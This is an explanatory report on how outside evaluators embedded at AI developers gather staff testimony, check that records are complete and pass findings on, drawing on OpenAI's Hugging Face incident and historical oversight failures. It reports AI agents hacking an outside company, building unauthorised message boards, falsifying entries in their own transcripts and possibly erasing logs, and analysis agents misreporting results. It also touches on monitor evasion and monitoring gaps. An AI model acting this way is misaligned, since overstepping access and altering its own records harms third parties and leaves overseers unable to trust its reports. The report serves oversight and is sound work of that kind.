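Evaluators can also send the company written questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen for an earlier METR review of one of its risk reports, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used those answers again. An evaluator can quote a written answer and hold the company to it later, but managers and lawyers may edit the answer first, so it is likely to give the company's agreed position and leave out an engineer's doubts.

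A questionnaire sent directly to staff can reveal those doubts, as Boeing's survey of its delegates did. If people don't trust a promise of anonymity, the evaluator can use *randomised response*. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern this year?" Anyone who gets heads answers yes and everyone else answers truthfully, so a yes reveals little about the person who gave it.

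The evaluator can still estimate the total. If 120 of 200 people answer yes, about 100 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The other 20 come from the roughly 100 people who got tails, which suggests that 20% of staff have kept quiet. The coin adds noise, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. In a team of 20 it would be over 40 points, which makes the method useless for the small groups that often do safety work.

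Old messages have an advantage over meetings and interviews, because staff wrote them before they knew an evaluator would read them. OpenAI's assessors lack this evidence because they cannot read the company's Slack.

Evaluators often get leads from informal talk with employees that they then have to confirm. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

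This protects OpenAI from rumours and keeps employees' remarks out of print. However, asking OpenAI to confirm a fact may reveal who mentioned it, especially if only three or four people knew. Apollo could reduce that risk by looking for independent evidence first, and by asking about several facts at once when it still needs an attestation.

### Why staff hold back

An employee who reports a problem takes a personal risk, mostly for other people's benefit. The employee may lose a manager's trust or a promotion even if nobody threatens dismissal. Staff may also want to protect colleagues, or may suspect that the evaluator will exaggerate a minor fault.

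Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and this applies to innocent conversations too. People need somewhere to try out half-formed ideas, and if an evaluator quotes a careless message in a report, staff will soon stop using the channel. It would be fairer to use such messages as leads and ask the people who wrote them what they meant.

Even willing employees may not know what they are allowed to share. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic considers information in these categories especially likely to leak. But a new architecture can create a safety problem if it lets a model reason at length without writing its steps in a form people can read. An Anthropic employee worried about such a design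 would have to guess how much of the concern they may share with METR.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

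The Wall Street Journal reports that the dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who had helped METR analyse the records of the break-in, denies giving The Information anything confidential.

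OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed and denied firing them for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

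Korbak and Balesni gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the underlying reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

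Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publicly giving details, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate a suspected leak of model designs. Deleted messages would make such an investigation harder, and would also make it harder for an innocent employee to prove that no confidential information was exchanged. But if Korbak's account is accurate and OpenAI refused to put its reasons in writing, other staff would be unable to learn what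 he had done wrong.

According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, and no survey shows how widespread the fear is. Even so, an employee who sees the company's official contact with METR lose his job, apparently because of how he did it, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator.

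In their open letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could then discipline a real leaker without alarming everyone else.

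### Developer staff as observers

Developers have also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams at work, according to Reuters. They fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or opening files from an unrelated project.

An observer is less useful in an interview. If an engineer accidentally reveals a trade secret, the evaluator has heard it even if an observer is present. The observer can interrupt or make a record, but agreeing beforehand which subjects are off limits would provide much of the same protection without a third person.

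Employees could be much less candid when a colleague is present as an observer. Suppose that each person who knows about a fault has a 30% chance of mentioning it in private and a 10% chance with a colleague listening. If four people know, the chance that the evaluator hears about it falls from 76% to 34%. If only one person knows, it falls from 30% to 10%. These percentages are invented, but an observer will tend to reduce the evaluator's chance of hearing about a fault by the largest proportion when the evaluator depends on a single source. The observer also learns which faults interest the evaluator, and could warn the teams responsible.

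Observation would do less harm if it covered screens and restricted areas but not interviews. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. If a developer insists on having an observer in interviews, the observer should come from outside the team under review and should not report who spoke or what they said unless a trade secret is at risk.

### What the law protects

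In the United States, section 50.7 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules forbids nuclear plant operators and their contractors to punish employees for giving the agency or their employer information about possible violations. A worker who suffers retaliation can ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay. The NRC can also fine the operator or act against its licence. Operators cannot use employment or settlement agreements to stop workers from giving the agency information.

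The rule still allows an employer to dismiss a whistleblower for an unrelated, legitimate reason. A similar rule for AI would let an outside body demand evidence from both OpenAI and Korbak, although it would not by itself show which of them was right.

The NRC also runs an allegation programme, which accepts safety concerns from anyone, including anonymously. Workers can take a concern to a resident inspector or call the agency. The NRC limits who learns a worker's identity and reports its findings to those it can contact. It sometimes asks the operator to look into an allegation, and the details may identify the source. Apollo's requests for attestation carry the same risk.

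AI developers' employees have narrower protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act does not protect reports to an evaluator from a nonprofit, and it may not cover an engineer in another job who happens to find a fault.

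The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and their staff, but only for breaches of the EU laws within its scope. It also lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint the evaluator's home organisation, and employees who used the channel would then be reporting to the evaluator through a legally recognised route.

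Embedded evaluators themselves have little protection against retaliation by the developer. It cannot dismiss them, because it does not employ them, so it would most likely retaliate by ending their access. The evaluators' open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, calls for protection from retaliation. While embedding remains voluntary, that protection has to come from the contract.

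### Terms that would let staff speak

A developer could fill much of the legal gap with four promises to its staff, starting with written permission to speak to the evaluator. The permission should cover any safety concern unless the developer has listed an exception. The table shows how the developer could handle the three kinds of information that Anthropic withholds from METR.

| Subject | What an employee may tell the evaluator |
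|---|---|
| Incidents, test results and weak safeguards | Everything, without asking first |
| Disagreement with a safety decision | Their own view and the reasons for it |
| Model architecture | How a design affects safety or monitoring, without technical details |
| Customer data | What went wrong, without the data |
| Legally privileged information | The underlying facts, without the lawyers' advice |

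Employees also need a private channel that the developer has approved, so nobody has to use a personal phone. The home organisation could run it and keep the messages for a fixed period. If the developer suspected a leak, an independent lawyer chosen by both sides could read the relevant messages and report only whether confidential information had left the company. This record could clear employees who were wrongly suspected, though they would have to give up disappearing messages.

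The third promise is protection from retaliation. Before dismissing or demoting someone who had spoken to the evaluator in the past year, the developer would have to give written reasons and show a board committee that it would have done the same without that contact. To keep conversations private, the home organisation would confirm the contact to the committee only if the employee invoked this protection. The developer should put the promise in its employment terms, because an employee may be unable to enforce a contract between the developer and the evaluator. A few people might contact the evaluator just to delay a deserved dismissal, but the committee could still approve it.

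A named person should decide what is confidential, with a deputy to cover absences. This person should not manage the team under review or investigate leaks, and should answer employees' questions within one working day. The developer should not punish anyone who relies on an answer in good faith. If no answer comes in time, the employee could tell the evaluator that a question is unresolved, and the evaluator could raise it with the developer.

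These terms would have helped Korbak more than Wang. Korbak could have spoken to Greenblatt on an approved channel, and a neutral reader could have checked the messages. Wang's dispute over an executive's email had little to do with evaluators, though written reasons would still have made the dispute easier for others to judge.

An evaluator who receives no messages on the channel cannot tell whether staff have no concerns or are afraid to raise them. The anonymous questionnaire could ask staff whether they know the channel exists and would use it. If many say no, the evaluator should treat the lack of complaints as very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

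## Checking that the information supplied is complete

An overseer given thousands of documents can be as poorly informed as one given none, because it cannot tell from them how many others exist. METR and Redwood Research had this problem at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They asked how OpenAI had chosen the records it gave them, and then measured how much was missing.

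### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, describe their work in detail in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about its agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. They planned to spend two days on site.

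The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording what one agent had thought and done. They also had about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission inside OpenAI's systems. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full message board of 1.2 million entries.

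In their first draft, the team warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how complete it was. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. They were also willing to continue with the data they had, provided they could state its limits. OpenAI preferred this because collecting the broader set would take much longer.

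On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This is a sensible start, but it finds only the kinds of activity the searcher already knows about. The team drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found the agent for only three of those.

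With a sample of only 15, finding three is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that roughly 30% of the activity was in the transcripts. It then invited the team back to look at a larger set.

On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler rule. It included every run that mentioned the message board and came from the relevant tests and dates. With the earlier transcripts, the team now had about 1,300. The team drew another 100 messages and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had produced the message. For six of the other seven, they found the likely author but not the action. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

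The larger set changed the team's account of events. They discovered that they had missed agents falsifying small parts of their own transcripts, and had mistaken an agent's name for the phase of a project. A reader of the second draft could not have spotted either error, although the draft warned that important events might be missing.

### The limits of a complete set

Reading this material took about $400,000 worth of AI use, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided this use for free and raised the team's rate limit for its models tenfold between the first visit and the last. An overseer who must analyse records with the developer's own models and computers depends on the developer for both the records and the ability to read them.

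The team delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team also did not have time to read much of what three of its 12 searches of the full set returned. Such gaps arise in the overseer's own review, so a developer cannot prevent them by handing over every record. The overseer can measure them by personally reading a random sample of the transcripts that the AI dismissed as unimportant.

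Commenters on the online forum LessWrong raised further objections to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected to using a model involved in the attack to analyse it. Another asked whether the team could have used a different company's model. That would reduce the risk of one model covering for another, but it might mean sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's computers would avoid sending them out.

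The objection about scope is the most serious, because no checking within the agreed dates can make up for it. OpenAI chose the dates. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The team saw only one transcript from before 7 July and had to accept OpenAI's word that it held back no critical steps from the days before. They also could not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it was published, so they could not compare it with their own evidence.

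### Withholding and poor record-keeping

The missing tenth of the agents' activity seems to have been lost for technical reasons. Agents ran in containers, closed environments that sometimes reset and erased recent history. The team estimated that these resets had removed 3% to 4% of the activity. Some transcripts also ended early for reasons nobody established. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had.

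The table lists the main reasons why a record may be missing or wrong. The reason matters to an overseer because better logging will not prevent deliberate withholding, and penalties for withholding will not recover a log erased by a reset.

| Reason | Hugging Face investigation | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a record | Transcripts gave no times for individual actions | Which events the system logs |
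| The record existed but was lost | Resets erased parts of transcripts | Whether losses coincide with known faults |
| The search missed it | The earlier transcripts held about 30% of the activity | The search terms, and the results of a simpler search |
| An AI agent altered it | About 7% of transcripts had falsified entries | A second log that agents cannot reach |
| A person held it back | No evidence of this | Whether damaging records go missing more often |

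To test for selective withholding, an overseer could draw 100 ordinary records and 100 from the hours after serious alarms. Suppose 10 of the ordinary records and 30 of the post-alarm records are missing. The difference of 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have an innocent explanation. An agent that attacks its own container may trigger an alarm and destroy the log at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues found weak evidence that agents' tampering had caused some resets. The test can therefore help an overseer decide which missing records to ask about, but it cannot establish who is to blame.

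A developer can also benefit from poor records without hiding anything, since it cannot be made to produce a log that never existed. If an overseer reports the same logging fault twice and the developer does not fix it, the overseer has reason to treat later gaps as deliberate. METR's 6 October post, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as other critical security systems. One way is to copy each log, as the agent works, to storage that neither the agent nor its project team can change.

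### Examining the system directly

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by studying the system that produces the records. METR did this during its three weeks at Anthropic in March. According to METR's *Red teaming Anthropic agent monitoring* (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff member substantial access to relevant internal systems and information, and made employees available to answer questions. He wrote a 26-page report for the company and found several weaknesses it had not known about, including the one it fixed within a day. METR judged that none of these weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report.

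A similar exercise took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation, and became public in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers on site and required them to use its devices, which never left the building. The researchers also found weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

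The researchers also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. An overseer who received every record in the monitoring system would still have seen none of the remaining 6% to 25%. The width of that range suggests that three weeks of deep access were not enough to determine how much traffic there was to monitor.

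METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes by the time they published. The obvious way to check them would be to repeat the original tests, which takes much less time than finding the faults did, provided someone can still get into the building. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly because it lets evaluators test whether corrections keep working.

### Finding out what should exist

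To check that the information supplied is complete, an overseer first needs a list of the records that should exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by outsiders. Such a log would be a useful starting list, but staff who wanted to hide an incident could leave it out of both the log and the files they give the overseer.

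The overseer should therefore build the list from sources that the people supplying the records do not control. Invoices from a cloud provider show how much computing the agents used. If incident tickets are numbered consecutively, the overseer should ask for an explanation when the numbers jump from 412 to 414. Companies that an agent has attacked also have their own records. For example, OpenAI ended the period under investigation on 13 July because, it said, the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face reported cutting off access at the same time, and the transcripts were consistent with this.

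In the Hugging Face investigation, the message board served as the list against which the transcripts could be checked. This worked well because agents wrote the messages and a separate system stored them, so anyone hiding an agent's activity would have had to remove it from both the board and the transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both, and by the time it copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to alter the board. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened but cannot rule it out.

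The final test could also miss agents that communicated only outside the message board. OpenAI picked most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the team tested them with messages from the same board, so such agents could be absent from both without lowering the score of 93 out of 100. The team therefore searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, which seemed to carry a small minority of the messages.

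An overseer who has two lists that different people compiled independently can use them to estimate how many items are on neither. Suppose the security team's tickets contain 60 incidents, interviews with engineers produce 40, and 30 appear in both. Three quarters of the incidents from interviews have a ticket, which suggests that the tickets cover about three quarters of all incidents. The total would then be about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, and since the two lists together contain 70 different incidents, about 10 are on neither.

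The two lists contain 70 different incidents between them, so about ten more are probably on neither. This will be an underestimate if dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists and dull ones on neither.

### How many records to check

Once the list exists, the overseer draws items from it at random and asks to see the record of each one. Let *f* be the share of records that are missing. A single draw has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a record that is present, so *n* draws all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

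*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the records are missing, 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding a gap. If one in 100 is missing, the same chance takes 299 draws. Dividing 3 by the missing share gives approximately the number of draws needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of records missing | Draws for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance with 29 draws | Chance with 299 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% | Almost 100% |
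| 5% | 59 | 77% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 25% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% | 26% |

The size of the full set hardly matters when it is large, so 299 draws work about as well for a million records as for 100,000. If an overseer finds no gap in 29 draws, it is unlikely that more than about a tenth of the records are missing, but the set may still be incomplete.

Sampling is a poor way to find one hidden document. If a developer has removed one report from a list of 100, the overseer has to check 95 of them for a 95% chance of noticing. It is better to check every item that could be serious, such as each alarm in the highest category, and to sample the routine ones.

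The formula depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the list does not come from the people who supplied the records. If they wrote the list, they can omit the same items from it and from the records, and the overseer will find no gaps however large the sample. The overseer also has to draw the sample, because a developer choosing the 29 files would choose ones it can find.

Another assumption is that the overseer will recognise a gap when they see one. If someone has replaced half of the missing records with convincing substitutes, the overseer can detect only the other half, and the number of draws needed when 10% of records are missing rises from 29 to 59. Small accuracy tests help the overseer spot substitutes. Wijk and colleagues had estimated the times of the agents' actions, and asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 of them. The estimates were within a few minutes of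 the true times.

Interviews give another check on whether a record is genuine. If a log lists an alarm as reviewed by an engineer at three in the afternoon, the overseer can ask that engineer what the alarm was about and why it was harmless. An engineer who doesn't remember may only have been busy that day, but one who says that nobody reviews those alarms has contradicted the log. Interviews also add items to the list. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the data came about.

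### Checking without notice

Staff who know a check is coming on the first of the month can fill gaps in the records the day before. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessment, timed by the evaluator, as one scheduling option. An overseer who already works in the building can do this easily by asking for 29 records and expecting them the same day.

The overseer could decide at random each morning whether to run a check, with a one-in-20 chance of doing so. That comes to about one check a month, and a check on one day would not make another less likely the next. Repeated checks also make up for small samples. If 5% of records are missing and stay missing, one check of 29 records has a 77% chance of revealing that some are missing, and three such checks together have a 99% chance.

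To prevent staff from creating records after the draw, the developer can give the overseer a frozen index of its files beforehand. The index should show when each file last changed. If the index is too sensitive to leave the building, the home organisation can keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the index.

Surprise checks interrupt engineers' work, and a team in the middle of an emergency may have good reason to ask for a day's delay. An evaluator who needs an escort or a new approval for each system cannot check it without warning, so the arrangement at OpenAI in July and August would have allowed few checks of this kind.

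### Measuring how well an arrangement works

Four figures can help a home organisation judge whether a developer is keeping its overseer informed: the share of serious events that the overseer first learned of from the developer, the delay between discovery and notice, the number of requests refused with and without reasons, and the number of gaps the overseer found. All four can mislead. The table compares two fictional developers over six months.

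| Indicator | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events first learned from the developer | 4 of 4 | 15 of 20 |
| Median delay from discovery to notice | 1 day | 3 days |
| Requests refused with reasons | 0 of 10 | 12 of 100 |
| Requests refused without reasons | 0 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| Gaps found in sampled records | 0 of 29 | 6 of 300 |

Developer A looks better on every line, but its overseer has asked for less and checked less. Developer A told its overseer about all four known events, but there may have been others, since the count leaves out any event that a developer successfully hides.

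This indicator also reflects both a developer's honesty and the quality of its monitoring. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have reported their role by then. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For each event that comes to light elsewhere, the overseer should therefore record whether anyone at the developer already knew of it.

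The delay before notice depends on which date counts as discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after its agents' activity had caused an outage, and restarted its tests two days later. If 5 July counts as the discovery, 24 days passed before OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research. If OpenAI discovered the problem only when it traced the break-in to its own agents, after 17 July, the delay was less than 12 days. Recording the dates of the event, the first alarm and the confirmation would make the length of the delay easier to settle. The longest delay deserves as much attention as the median, because the median can stay at one day even when a serious report waits for months.

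Counts of refusals leave out requests that the developer narrows or postpones. On 3 August, the team asked OpenAI for broader data but said the request was optional, so OpenAI could leave it unmet without refusing. The team sent a similar proposal ten days later, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of the data. A count would show no refusals, though the team worked with a minority of the relevant transcripts for most of the investigation. Counts also miss any requests that overseers do not make because they expect a refusal. The reasons for refusals need to be examined as well as counted, since a developer can cite "intellectual property" every time.

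Developer B's six gaps in 300 records suggest that about 2% are missing, and probably between 1% and 4%. Developer A's check found no gaps, but that result is consistent with a tenth of its records being missing, so there is better evidence that B's records are nearly complete. The Hugging Face investigation was working best when it found the most gaps. The team could not identify who wrote 12 of 15 messages, so it could show OpenAI why it needed more data. If the number of gaps falls, the records may have improved or the overseer may be checking less carefully. The home organisation can find out which by occasionally sending a second person to repeat a check from the same list.

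## Passing findings to colleagues, boards and governments

A second check makes a finding more reliable, but it can't protect anyone until the finding reaches somebody with the power to act. Overseers have also failed to pass findings on, sometimes because their hosts stopped them and sometimes because no rule specified whom to tell.

### The FBI officers at the CIA

In early 2000, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had met other members in Malaysia and held a multiple-entry US visa. He flew to Los Angeles that January. On 11 September 2001, he and four others crashed an airliner into the Pentagon.

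The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which handles terrorism inside the United States, had liaison officers in the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* describes their work in the chapter *Two September 11 Hijackers*. On 5 January 2000, an FBI agent whom the chapter calls Dwight drafted a message to tell the FBI about the travel and visa of Mihdhar, one of the two hijackers. A CIA officer added a note asking Dwight, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, to hold the message for now. About a week later, Dwight asked whether he should drop it or rewrite it. Investigators found no reply. The message was never sent, and years later none of the people involved could remember why.

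On the same day, the CIA officer who had written the note told colleagues in an internal cable that the visa information had gone to the FBI. The inspector general found no evidence that it had, but anyone who read the cable would have thought the FBI had the information. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the hijackers' travel in the first three months of 2000.

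Dwight could read the information but could not send it on without the CIA's approval, and he had no agreed way to appeal when approval didn't come. The FBI had not prepared for this. The FBI office that sent him wrote his performance reviews, but CIA managers chose his work. Another liaison officer said he had received no instructions about his duties and read only the cables whose subject lines looked interesting. A more senior liaison officer tried to read everything and found the volume overwhelming. He left in January 2000, and the FBI did not fill his post until July.

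The FBI did not learn until late August 2001 that Mihdhar had been in the country. Earlier notice would have given it about 20 months to look for him instead of about two weeks, though that might not have stopped the attacks. The CIA's inspector general found no "silver bullet" that would have.

The contract should let embedded evaluators tell their home organisation about any safety concern without the developer's approval. If the developer wants to withhold a technical detail, a named person should say so in writing within a day, and the evaluator should be able to appeal the refusal to someone more senior.

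The investigation also shows why it is useful to record what an overseer opens. The CIA had not disclosed Dwight's draft to the inspector general, but in February 2004 investigators came across its title in a list of the documents that FBI employees had opened at the CIA. Developers log evaluators' activity mainly to catch misuse, but the home organisation should be able to get a copy of the log if it later needs to establish what its staff saw.

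### Two agencies at Lehman Brothers

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put staff inside its rival Lehman Brothers to monitor it every day. Lehman failed that September. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why.

The New York Fed designed stress tests to see whether Lehman could survive if its lenders pulled out, as Bear Stearns's lenders had. Lehman failed two of them, and failed again when the New York Fed changed the assumptions. It passed a version it had designed itself. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) highlights a passage in which Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, writes that no agency seems to have required Lehman to act on the results.

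The SEC regulated Lehman but had little experience judging whether a bank could keep paying its debts during a panic, while the New York Fed had that experience but no legal power over Lehman. Valukas believed the two agencies could have dealt with part of the trouble by pooling their expertise, according to Courthouse News.

Both agencies studied Lehman's liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets it kept for an emergency. Shortly before it failed, Lehman reported $41 billion of liquidity, but more than $15 billion of that was already tied up, mostly as security for other firms. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) found that by 12 September Lehman could readily have turned less than $2 billion into cash, and that the two agencies had not shared everything they learned about the reserve. They had agreed in July 2008 to exchange information, but officials faced no penalty for withholding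 it, and nobody had the job of comparing what the two teams knew.

Valukas thought better communication would have raised the alarm earlier. That can't be verified, and even if he was right, Lehman's property losses were so large that an earlier alarm might only have made its collapse more orderly.

OpenAI's four assessors are in a similar position to the two agencies. Suppose that METR finds a tendency to deceive in the large training run it is studying, while Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests rarely look for deception. Each finding is worrying alone, and together they suggest that OpenAI could release a deceptive model without noticing. All four assessors already have confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, so it would risk little by letting them talk to one another. Their contracts could require them to share anything relevant to another assessor's questions and to meet every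 two weeks. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that each assessor should begin these meetings by sharing what the others are unlikely to know.

### Boar's Head

In the summer of 2024, listeria in deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made 61 people ill, and ten of them died. State inspectors, who enforced federal rules under an agreement with the US Department of Agriculture, had been visiting the plant daily. The department's records show that they reported 69 violations in the year to the start of August 2024, including mould, insects, dripping condensation and meat residue on equipment. In 2022, federal officials had found major problems with the plant's condition. The department's review in January 2025 concluded that poor sanitation had contributed to the outbreak.

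These inspectors had written down what they saw, and their agency could stop production by withdrawing them, since an American meat plant cannot operate without inspection. The agency used that power only at the end of July 2024, after people had fallen ill. Until then, the plant could deal with each violation separately, by cleaning a surface or repairing a leak, and the record was then closed.

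A rule that referred any plant with six reports in a calendar month to a senior official would have applied to this plant at least once, because 69 reports in that period mean that at least one month had six or more. But a large plant can accumulate many trivial reports, so a rule based on the total would send supervisors to many safe plants. It would be better to count repeats of the same fault, particularly faults that can contaminate food. The department has since announced more training for inspectors in recognising systemic problems and closer supervision of the states that inspect on its behalf.

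AI developers also close incidents one at a time. An evaluator may see three tickets in two months in which an agent used a password it should not have had, each closed when an engineer changed the password. The third ticket should automatically go to someone who can investigate why agents keep finding passwords.

### Confidentiality inside the home organisation

An evaluator will usually want colleagues to check a finding before it reaches a board or a government, but the developer may not allow this. METR's 26-page report on its March placement went to Anthropic in full. A redacted version went to only some of METR's staff (METR, 2026).

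There are good reasons for these restrictions, and a developer could reasonably conclude that fewer copies of a report are safer. A detailed account of how to evade a monitor is useful to anyone who wants to evade it, including an AI agent that comes across the text. Attackers also target evaluators' computers. In an August update on its security, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

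When an evaluator shares a finding without its details, fewer people can find mistakes in it. A colleague who reads that "a setting" caused "a monitoring gap" cannot tell whether the evaluator has overestimated how serious the gap is or missed a worse one. If the evaluator resigns, the home organisation also loses the details. METR has said it is exploring how to use more of the detail from the exercise in its later risk reports, which will be difficult if the staff who write them have not seen it.

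Walls do less harm if they depend on what each reader needs. The table sets out one arrangement.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Evaluators on site and two cleared reviewers at the home organisation | Everything, including how to reproduce the fault |
| Other home-organisation staff who assess the developer | The fault, its severity and the quality of the evidence, without names of systems |
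| The organisation's teams at other developers | The type of fault to look for, without the company's name |
| A government body, if the concern goes that far | A nearly complete report, without trade secrets that do not affect the danger |

The two reviewers could read the full report on the developer's computers, so no copy has to leave the building. At least one should have no part in the placement, and the developer should not be able to choose either of them.

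### Sharing across developers

Developers worry more about a rival learning their secrets than about how an evaluator's home organisation stores them. Reuters reported in October that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator working at both might reveal secrets unintentionally, for example by asking an engineer at one company why it doesn't use the other's training methods.

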